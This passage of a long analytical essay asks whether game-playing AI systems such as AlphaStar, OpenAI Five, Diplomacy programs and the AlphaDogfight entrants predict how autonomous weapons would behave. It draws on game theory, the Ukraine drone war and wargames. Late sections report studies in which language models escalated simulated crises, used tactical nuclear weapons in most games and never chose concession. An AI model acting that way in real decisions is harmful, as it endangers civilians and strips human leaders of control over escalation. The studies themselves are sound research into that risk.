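where $e$ is the error from whatever the simulator gets wrong. More trials reduce the uncertainty about $p_{\text{sim}}$ but do nothing to $e$.

Training has also become much cheaper. Sokota and colleagues report that an earlier industrial effort at Stratego used millions of dollars' worth of computing but produced a program that was still weaker than the best humans. Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The Generals.io program trained for seven days on four graphics chips and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

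OpenAI Five's 180 days are therefore no longer a good guide to how long it takes to train a superhuman player, although both of these games are much easier to simulate than Dota 2. Small armies and companies can now afford this kind of training, but they still need a simulator. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which someone can build "fast, accurate simulators". Cheaper training may make the interaction claim more likely to come true, because if both sides can retrain their weapons every week, tests against the other side's weapons will soon be out of date.

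General-purpose language models learn mostly from text and can respond to a situation described in a paragraph without first playing it millions of times, as they did in Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Developers also train them by trial and error, but often on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the model can try again. It is unclear how much of the resulting skill carries over to war. Books about past wars can't replace this kind of practice, because nobody can observe what would have happened if, for example, Austria-Hungary had accepted Serbia's reply in July 1914.

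A system that can act without practice still has to be shown to be safe, and the $3/n$ bound does not depend on how the system learned. A language model that had never fought a simulated battle would need the same 30,000 encounters without a failure as a policy with 180 days of training.

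## Does it matter that the opponents were held still?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five trained against opponents that kept changing, so the objection about fixed opponents applies mainly to how their makers tested them afterwards. DeepMind rated AlphaStar in games against people who did not know when they were playing it and had little chance to study it, whereas an enemy army would know what it was facing and could study it for months.

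An opponent can react to every move and still be stationary, meaning that its policy never changes. If the runner on the five-by-five board always steps directly away from the chaser, the chaser learns after enough games to drive it into a corner. An adapting runner would lose a few games this way and then start dodging towards the middle.

### Inside AlphaStar's league

The league had twelve policies, four for each of StarCraft's three races, and all twelve started from networks that imitated human players. A matchmaking program chose the opponent for every game. A main policy played 35% of its games against the latest main policies and 50% against fixed copies of earlier league members. The other 15% were against past exploiters and old main policies that it could no longer beat.

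When it drew from the saved copies, the program favoured difficult opponents. If a policy beat opponent $B$ with probability $w_B$, its chance of meeting $B$ was

$$\Pr(B) = \frac{(1-w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-w_C)^p}$$

where the sum runs over all the saved opponents and $p$ sets how strongly the program favours the hard ones. Say $p$ is 2, and a policy beats its three saved opponents 100%, 70% and 40% of the time. The weights are 0, 0.09 and 0.36. The policy therefore spends 80% of these games on the opponent that usually beats it, and none on the one it always beats. Vinyals and colleagues wanted each policy to beat everyone, because a policy with a good average can still be easy to exploit.

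Each main exploiter played the current main policies until it beat all three in more than 70% of games or ran out of time. The program then saved a copy, so that the main policies would keep facing the same strategy, and reset the exploiter to the imitation network to look for another. The league exploiters searched for strategies that beat every saved player.

In a game that the StarCraft professional Dario Wünsch showed to a reporter, AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Oriol Vinyals gave much of the credit for this tidier defence to the exploiters, since one of them would probably have got through any gap.

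The exploiters also improved AlphaStar's overall play. In a simplified experiment on one map, main policies that trained only among themselves reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

Another comparison from the same experiments shows that a policy can have a high rating and still have a weakness. A policy trained by self-play without saved opponents reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for main policies that also practised against saved copies. But it had lost some of its ability to beat its own earlier versions. It won only 46% of games on average against the hardest of them, compared with about 70% for the main policies.

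However, all this practice took place inside one project. DeepMind chose the network design, the human games to imitate and the matchmaking rules for every member of the league. It also trained the 17 opponents that it kept out of the league to test AlphaStar on unfamiliar strategies. An enemy's engineers would start from different data and could look for weaknesses that no exploiter in the league had searched for. OpenAI Five trained with even less variety, since it played only against current and older copies of itself.

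### Games against strangers

For its final rating, AlphaStar played 90 games on the public server, 30 with each race. Its opponents had agreed to take part but did not know which games were against AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues say they wanted to measure its strength under "approximately stationary conditions". They acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

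Those conditions were hard to maintain. In an earlier round of tests, the account lost its anonymity after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped the round while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. It spread the final games over several accounts, partly so that AlphaStar would not be recognised. DeepMind also avoided unfamiliar maps. Blizzard, which makes StarCraft II, changed the selection of maps a few weeks before testing, and DeepMind used only the four that remained from the old selection instead of retraining AlphaStar.

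Players who thought they had met AlphaStar posted recordings online. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that the suspected accounts made mistakes skilled people almost never make. They blocked themselves into their base with their own buildings, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck, and kept using tactics that were not working. Korzekwa was writing before DeepMind published its final results, so some of these games probably involved a half-trained version. But *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October announcement, reports that the professional player MaNa could still spot some of the finished system's weaknesses.

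AlphaStar could not adapt to its opponents in the same way. Its network received everything it had observed since the start of the current game, but nothing from earlier games. If a player had beaten it ten times with the same trick, it would have started the eleventh game having learned nothing from those losses.

### MaNa's sixth game

MaNa lost his first five games against AlphaStar on 19 December 2018. He had little chance to learn from them because DeepMind picked a different policy from the league for each game, so a weakness he noticed in one might be missing from the next.

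MaNa played a sixth game live on 24 January 2019 and won it with harassing attacks that AlphaStar handled badly. He was facing a different version of AlphaStar from those he had played in December, so the win doesn't by itself show that he had adapted and the machine had not. The December versions saw every visible part of the map at once. The January prototype had to move a camera around, as people do, and had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the earlier versions.

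Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered more than a flaw that had been there all along. He points out that the policies that beat MaNa had won 94% of their league games against policies with about as much training as the prototype.

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, gives some reason to doubt this. The camera version scored above 7,000 points on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, roughly level with the policies that had beaten MaNa in December. If the prototype he played was that strong, the league had given a high rating to a policy with a weakness that one professional could find in a single game. One game is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

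### Three thousand teams look for a weakness

OpenAI tested adaptation deliberately, and on a much larger scale, in the Arena, a series of public matches held from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether creative play could consistently beat the system. A total of 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and ONE Esports reports that players shared weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. This time the system may have been the side that could not adapt. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off its learning for the event.

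OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate counts the 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Berner and colleagues note that people left some of these right after the teams had chosen their heroes. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Excluding them hardly changes the win rate, but people made far fewer serious attempts to beat OpenAI Five than the total number of games.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, but one of them accounted for ten of its 42 defeats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). If every game had carried the same 0.6% risk of defeat, a team would have needed about 1,700 games on average to win ten, so this team evidently had a method. According to ONE Esports, the team avoided large battles, which OpenAI Five relied on heavily, and attacked along separate routes. Its players used invisibility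 to strike buildings and escape, and bought equipment that let them destroy the main building quickly once it was exposed.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, saw the Arena as evidence of robustness. He told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-written game programs suffer from. This seems fair, since the first human win came only after 459 games and the successful method took skill. But an army can spend months training its crews to use a difficult method that works, and researchers later found repeatable ways to beat the best Go programs.

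Brockman also distinguished between weaknesses that OpenAI could fix by training and those it could not. He thought OpenAI Five could learn to deal with invisibility, whereas further training would not change its hand-written parts. How much a weakness fixable by training matters depends on whether the developers can retrain the system before the enemy has exploited that weakness much.

### When the enemy reverses the mix

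Suppose an enemy attacks with two tactics, A and B. A specialised counter stops A 90% of the time but B only 30% of the time. A general policy stops each of them 65% of the time. If the enemy uses A for a share $q$ of its attacks, the counter's overall success rate is

$$0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.6q$$

| Share of attacks using A | Specialised counter | General policy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 65% |
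| 58% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 42% | 65% |
| 0% | 30% | 65% |

If a trial is held while the enemy uses A 80% of the time, the counter will correctly come out ahead. If the enemy then uses A only 20% of the time, the counter's success rate drops from 78% to 42%, although the weapon is unchanged. An enemy that understood the counter would stop using A altogether. DeepMind's matchmaking rule pushed AlphaStar towards the general policy by giving it the most practice against the opponents that beat it most often.

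Retraining can rescue the specialised approach if it is fast enough. Say the enemy reverses its mix every $T$ weeks, and the defender takes $R$ weeks to field a new counter that is just as good against the new mix. The defender stops 42% of attacks for the first $R$ weeks and 78% after that, which gives an average of

$$78 - 36\,\frac{R}{T}$$

per cent. This is better than the general policy's 65% only if $R$ is less than about 36% of $T$. If the enemy changes every six weeks, the defender has just over two weeks to notice the change, collect examples, retrain, test the result and install it.

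OpenAI's "surgery" technique let its engineers keep up with changes every week or two, but retraining from scratch took two months. At that pace, specialised counters would be worthwhile only against an enemy that waited about five and a half months between changes.

### How quickly the air war changes

Russia has changed its mix of drones during the air war over Ukraine. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) describe how Russia escalated its attacks in 2026 with both conventional and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed interceptors. According to Kryzhanivska, 70% of the 96 strike drones Russia launched on 28 August were jet-powered.

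Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* reports that Russia sent jet-powered Shaheds to outrun Ukraine's mobile gun teams, which had become effective against the propeller-driven version. It also reports that when interceptor drones began to catch one of the jet models, the Geran-3, Russia added the faster Geran-4 and the Geran-5, which has a different design. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that Russia has also fitted some Shaheds with jammers to suppress the interceptors.

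A tactic can do damage without defeating the whole defence. Vivdych (2026) argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that the jets threaten the cheap interceptors that keep Ukraine's air defence affordable, though they do not beat its missiles.

Ukraine needed several months to recover. Early in the summer of 2026, nearly half of the jet-powered drones got through (Muchitsch, *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, 2026). In September, Ukrainian companies were trying to build faster interceptors (Adamowski, *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*, 2026). On 1 October, the defenders were still struggling to keep up (ABC News, *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, 2026).

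The interception rate was improving by 27 October, though Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned that disruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened this progress. Muchitsch puts the rate at nearly 80% by early December, up from 50–60%. The latest figure comes from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success, but the earlier reports of trouble also came largely from the Ukrainian side.

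Other parts of the contest move faster. Russian forces sometimes get around jamming within a few weeks by experimenting with radio frequencies, the war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA. Some small Ukrainian drones switch channels automatically when jammed, according to Schwennesen in *Eyewitness to war*. That switch happens before anyone could retrain the jammer.

Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that the war has compressed years of development into weeks or even days. The slower recovery against the jets is compatible with this, because developing a fix takes less time than mass-producing it and training crews to use it. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) says that how Ukrainian units have absorbed new technology, down to the squad, is a more significant adaptation than the technology itself.

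Computing time probably wouldn't stop engineers from retraining weapons already in the field at this pace. The Generals.io program needed only a week of training, and updating an image recogniser may take less. But engineers first need examples of the new threat, and after training they have to test the new software and install it on thousands of weapons. They are most likely to save time by shortening the tests, and a hasty update could introduce a worse weakness than the one it removes.

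None of these accounts gives a time for the whole process, so $R$ is unknown for the weapons over Ukraine. They also attribute much of the recovery to faster interceptors, and retraining cannot help an interceptor that is too slow to reach its target.

### Predictions about an enemy that learns

An adapting enemy is a problem for the performance claim even in interception, where stable physics and a clear score otherwise favour the machine. A high success rate this month shows only that the weapon works against this month's attacks. The Arena suggests that a well-trained policy can hold off thousands of adapting opponents for four days, but it is little evidence of how a policy would do over four months, or against professional opponents who can build new equipment.

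Adapting opponents support the novelty claim because they force each other to find new tactics. Early in AlphaStar's league, the policies favoured risky surprise attacks, but as training went on they switched to other strategies, such as building a stronger economy. The new tactics did not last long either. One saved player was part of the league's equilibrium, the mixture of players that was hardest to exploit, for only five days before newer players completely dominated it. A surprising military tactic may also stop working soon after the enemy has seen it. People can find such tactics too, as the team with ten wins did.

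Brittleness is also more dangerous when the enemy can adapt. An enemy that finds a weakness will keep using it until somebody fixes it, whereas bad weather exposes one by chance and then passes. Training against exploiters reduces the number of weaknesses, but only an opponent from outside the project can reveal the ones that its developers' methods tend to miss.

The league is also the closest these projects came to the situation in the interaction claim, in which opposing machines keep adapting to each other. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors loops among its players that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main policies alone. The main policies made steady progress partly because a central program saw every result and decided who played whom. Two armies at war have no such program. Each would retrain its weapons against the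 enemy's latest version, knowing only its own side of the results, and together they could cycle through tactics in a way neither had planned.

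## Does it matter that nothing political depends on a game?

The contest ended when OpenAI Five beat OG for the second time, and neither side had to consider whether an ally would object or whether winning had been worth the losses. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War* (1832) that war continues politics by other means. A government fights to obtain something, and it should stop when the losses outweigh the value of what it wants. A general who wins a battle but brings a new enemy into the war may leave the country worse off.

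Go, StarCraft duels and Dota 2 are zero-sum. One side's win is the other's loss, so no result is bad for both, but many results of a war are. The American economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory of strategy on that fact. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he treated most conflicts as bargaining between opponents who want different things but share an interest in avoiding disaster. Two nuclear powers may both want the same island, but each would rather give it up than fight a nuclear war over it.

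### The minimax theorem

In a one-move version of the chasing game, the runner hides in the left or right corner and the chaser searches one of them. The chaser scores +1 for finding the runner and −1 otherwise, and the runner scores the opposite. If the chaser always searches the left corner, it will lose to any runner that knows this. It can avoid this by tossing a coin to choose the corner, which gives it an average score of zero whatever the runner does.

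The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a safe mixture like the coin toss. Let $A_{ij}$ be the first player's payoff when that player chooses action $i$ and the opponent chooses action $j$. If the players choose their actions with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_j$, the minimax theorem is

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j A_{ij} \;=\; \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\,\sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j A_{ij} \;=\; v$$

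On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the opponent, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so revealing the mixture first does not put a player at a disadvantage. The number $v$ is the *value* of the game, which is zero for the two corners.

A policy that plays the safe mixture will therefore average at least $v$ against any opponent, including one its developers have never seen. If two companies separately train equilibrium policies for the same game, the first player's policy guarantees it an average of at least $v$, and the second player's policy limits that average to at most $v$. The average result must then be $v$, even if the companies found different equilibria.

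### Hold or strike

Now imagine two countries whose armed drone swarms face each other across a strait during a crisis. Each swarm can hold its fire or strike. The table gives the payoffs, with the first country's listed first.

| | Second country holds | Second country strikes |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First country strikes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries hold, one that switches to striking gets 3 instead of 4. If both strike, one that switches to holding gets 0 instead of 1. In either case, neither country can gain by changing its choice alone, so the game has two equilibria in which each side's choice is certain. Both countries prefer the one in which they hold.

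Which action is better depends on $q$, the probability that the other side will strike. Holding is better when

$$4(1-q) > 3(1-q) + q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A country that wants peace should therefore strike first if it thinks the other side will probably attack. Schelling called this danger the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, because each side knows the other has the same reason to be afraid.

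The policy that is safe in zero-sum games works badly here. A country that holds could get 0, while one that strikes gets at least 1, so a country that prepares for the worst will strike. If both strike, each gets 1 instead of the 4 it would get if both held.

Training each country's policy separately can also produce policies that do badly against each other. In simple self-play, both copies of a policy begin by choosing at random, so each strikes half the time. The two actions are then equally good, and luck in the first few games can push training towards either equilibrium. One country's copies may learn to hold while the other's learn to strike. Each set of engineers will see a stable policy that does well against itself. When the two policies play each other, the first country gets 0 and the second gets 3, although the second would have got 4 by holding.

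The engineers could also remove the peaceful equilibrium through their choice of reward. In $U_i = J_i + V_i$, the fight itself ($J_i$) can be zero-sum even though its political consequences ($V_i$) are not.

| Actions | Result of the fight, $J$ | Political consequences, $V$ | Total, $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first strikes | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 0 |
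| Both strike | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A policy trained only on the result of the fight, $J$, will always strike, because striking improves $J$ whatever the other side does. Adding the political consequences, $V$, to the reward would not help if the engineers then subtracted the opponent's reward, as OpenAI did for Dota 2. $V$ is the same for both sides here, so the subtraction would cancel it out.

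Better weapons can have the same effect. If an improvement raises the payoff for striking alone from 3 to 5, striking becomes the better choice even against a side that holds. Both countries would then strike and get 1 each. Both countries' weapons could therefore perform as claimed and still leave both countries worse off.

The better choice also depends heavily on how badly a first strike hurts the victim. If the victim's payoff were −10 instead of 0, holding would be better only when $q$ was below 1 in 12. If enough of the victim's weapons survived to raise the payoff to 1, holding would be better unless the other side was certain to strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, similarly argues that, for nuclear weapons, the effect of AI will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning whether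 a country can still retaliate after an attack.

False alarms can push $q$ over the threshold. Suppose a system starts with a 10% estimate that the enemy is about to attack, and its alarm sounds in 90% of real attacks and 10% of other cases. In 100 such situations, the alarm would sound for nine of the 10 real attacks and nine of the 90 other cases, so a single alarm raises the estimate to 50%.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives a reason to worry less about this. Wars are rare, so a system trained on past events should start with a very low estimate of the chance of war. If it started at 0.1%, the same alarm would raise the estimate only to about 0.9%. This is reassuring for routine patrols but less so during a crisis, when the peacetime frequency of war is a poor starting point.

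### Separately trained Diplomacy players

The board game Diplomacy is a practical example of how separate training can lead to incompatible equilibria. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players submit their orders at the same time. An attack often needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player, so players need allies even though they are rivals.

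Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without negotiation. DORA learned only by playing against itself. A player can have more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of orders in a turn, so one network first proposed a short list for each player. DORA then calculated an approximate equilibrium among these options, using a second network to estimate how good each resulting position was. It also tried changing the orders of neighbouring units in case the list had missed something better. Both networks then learned from the result.

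The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version, France against Austria. They invited several of that version's best human players and let them practise against DORA before the official games. The seven-player tests used SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games.

| Match | Average score | Score if equally good |
|---|---|---|
| DORA against top humans, two players, 26 games | 78% | 50% |
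| One DORA against six SearchBots | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| One SearchBot against six DORAs | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| One DORA against six from a second training run | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| One from the second run against six of the first | 3.2% | 14.3% |

The 78% includes a correction for luck. The last two rows matter most for autonomous weapons, because the two runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting numbers. Each run produced copies that worked well together but did badly among the other run's copies. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs had settled on different equilibria. For example, two players may both want to attack a third, but they have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports it. Either arrangement works if both players follow it, but the attack fails if they follow different ones.

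Seven-player Diplomacy is not a direct test of hold-or-strike because it is still zero-sum. The guarantee fails in the seven-player game because several players can cooperate against the others, and between two armies because both can lose. A strong policy may also fall short of the guarantee even in a game the theorem covers. A program trained specifically to beat the two-player version of DORA won 90.5% of their games.

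Human examples can steer a program towards equilibria that people use. When the researchers started from networks trained on human games, the resulting program scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs, so it had become compatible with human-like players rather than with strangers in general. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) develops this remedy by penalising its program, Diplodocus, for straying from human play as it learns.

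Meta used a related approach for Cicero (2022), which played the full game and negotiated in English. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) explains that Cicero combined planning algorithms with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters and needed extensive training on human games. Meta entered it anonymously in 40 online games, where it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

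Cicero seems to have won more through tactics than diplomacy. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, totaling more than 200 player-hours. They converted the messages into a formal notation for meaning to separate plans for moves from other talk. Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them.

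Cicero and Diplodocus could learn conventions from thousands of human games. There is no such record of opposing drone swarms in a crisis. A convention would also help only if both sides trained on it. Governments could agree on one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for warships and aircraft operating near each other at sea.

Unfamiliar moves are especially risky without such conventions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, on a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early. Human players would often see this as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. In Diplomacy, the effects of such a move end with the game. The novelty claim is more worrying for real weapons, because a clever new manoeuvre may also look like the start of an attack.

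### A wargame with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. According to a 2020 article by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not understand why. Confusing an opponent is useful in a zero-sum game, but in a crisis a confused opponent may assume the worst.

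The blockade failed, and China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft, and the two allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after taking losses. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

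RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The sequence of moves is better evidence about signals than about speed, because the players had time to discuss the strange blockade, and Japan and the United States deliberately sank the submarine. Another cause of the escalation was that each side found it easy to attack machines when nobody would die. This was one game with imagined technology, and different players might have avoided the war.

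RAND's researchers thought escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines decided and people were in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China decided when to escalate. So a government may accept RAND's advice about safety and still be reluctant to follow it.

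CSIS tested a related question with a more controlled design. In early 2023, it gave 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience the same fictional crisis between two nuclear powers. It told one randomly chosen group how advanced the rival's AI was and left the other uncertain. Having this information had no statistically significant effect on how the players first responded. More than 60% in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves, and many looked for ways to calm the crisis.

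With only 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The organisers also scripted the rival's moves in advance, so no AI on either side responded to anything. The result is some evidence that experienced people do not panic merely because an enemy has AI, but the experiment did not test what the AI would do.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have let language models make all the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which one model ran all eight fictional nations. On each of 14 turns, every nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran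 each combination ten times.

Scores for each action ranged from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models showed some initial escalation, even in the scenario without a starting conflict, where GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." The standard GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them.

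Most of the increases between the start and end of the simulations were not statistically significant, and these models are several generations old. Rivera and colleagues also gave some nations conflicting goals and acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study how the models would behave without such goals.

Kenneth Payne's simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* came closer to an encounter between separately built systems. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another and copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. A rule simulating accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level action more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

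At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose one of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because of the accident rule. Opponents reduced their level of escalation in response to nuclear threats and attacks only 25% of the time.

But Payne designed the contest to be zero-sum. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The territorial score did not include civilian deaths. In terms of the hold-or-strike example, the models were playing for something close to $J$, and $V$ appeared mainly in the description of the crisis. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects the game's rules.

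The rules cannot explain everything, because different pairs of models behaved differently under them. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline, and Gemini twice cited its rival's record of restraint shortly before suffering a devastating attack. This gives some support to the interaction claim, since a model's behaviour with one opponent was a poor guide to what would happen with another. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident about every pattern.

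Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on wargaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because their training texts are full of deterrence theory and public threats, whereas officials often express their doubts in private.

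In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) propose a different explanation. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let the AI players choose their own aims. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

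This fits the idea that the objective drives escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a menu, so the two experiments differ in more than the objective. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered, and they propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, changing these features separately.

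A game with simulated stakes can show how a particular model responds to certain instructions, which is useful if an army plans to deploy that model with similar ones. It is less informative about the value of avoiding a war. Neither a model nor a human player loses anything if a fictional city burns, although people have experience of what real losses mean. Running the game more times doesn't solve this problem, because its payoffs still differ from those of a real crisis.

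### Would leaders have time to stop it?

Political leaders could refuse to let a clash between machines become a war. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. CSIS expects leaders to behave similarly with AI, by slowing a crisis down and leaving important decisions to people.

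That is plausible if the first clash destroys only machines and then stops. Two swarms might fight for thirty seconds, faster than anyone could intervene, and still leave both governments days to decide what to do next. The danger is that the clash hits something that a government cannot ignore, such as a ship with a crew. If the swarms exchange fire $r$ times a second, someone stops them after $t$ seconds, and each exchange has an independent chance $e$ of such a hit, the total risk is

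$$1-(1-e)^{rt}$$

With five exchanges a second and a risk of 1 in 1,000 each time, stopping after ten seconds gives a total risk of about 5%. Stopping after a minute gives about 26%. Engineers could reduce the risk without relying on a quick human decision, for example by programming a swarm to withdraw after a fixed number of shots. But a country whose swarm withdraws while the enemy's keeps firing may end up with the payoff of 0. No authority can pause both swarms in the way that a futures exchange paused trading in a contract for everyone during the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices.

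Leaders may also deliberately give up the ability to intervene. Schelling argued that limiting one's own options can make a threat more convincing, because the enemy knows one cannot easily back down. The players in RAND's wargame used this logic when they changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, explains that a fast autonomous weapon may make a threat more credible but weaken the reassurance that deterrence also requires. The enemy has to believe it will avoid punishment if it complies, and nobody may be able to stop the punishment in time.

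The threat may not work, because the enemy has to know about it and a software setting is hard to show. In RAND's game, Japan and the United States switched their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous operation during an exercise, and China only watched. A government that tried the same with offensive weapons could deter no one and still lose the ability to stop its own attack.

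## What happens when separately built systems meet?

In self-play, one developer chooses the reward, the simulator and usually the network for both sides. Opposing armies share none of these, so self-play is poor evidence of what their weapons will do when they meet.

Some evidence comes from contests between programs that rival teams built separately. More comes from markets and battlefields, where automated systems have met without anyone planning it.

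### Eight programs in a dogfight

The AlphaDogfight Trials, funded by DARPA, are the best-known contest of this kind with a military subject. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran them. Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, each built a program to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. In the final, in August 2020, the programs fought the laboratory's own programs on the first day and each other on the second. The top four then competed in a knockout, with 20 fights in each match, and the winner, built by a small company, Heron Systems, fought an experienced F-16 pilot.

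| Match | Score in kills |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems against Aurora | 17–2 |
| Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin (final) | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems against the human pilot | 5–0 |

Scharre gives the score against the human as 15–0 without explaining it. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, count five fights, as does DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who designed Lockheed Martin's program, report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that it also beat a human pilot 5–0. Scharre's figure may therefore combine several programs' results, but none of these sources confirms this.

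Heron's program won mainly by flying straight at its opponent while firing, then veering away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, though pilots in training must stay 500 feet apart. The human pilot had watched the earlier matches and tried to evade these attacks. He survived longer in the last fight but never fired a shot.

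Scharre stresses that nobody programmed the tactic, which makes it good evidence for the novelty claim. The contest's rules explain much of its appeal, however. The simulated guns fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed within a narrow cone at an enemy between 500 and 3,000 feet away, at a rate per second of

$$D(d) = \frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet. Suppose two jets fly at each other and the gap closes by 1,000 feet a second. They cross the firing zone in 2.5 seconds, during which the average rate is 0.5, so a perfectly aimed pass does 1.25 units of damage. A pilot who had worked into position 500 feet behind the enemy would need 1.25 seconds of steady aim to do the same. The head-on pass skips the work of getting there.

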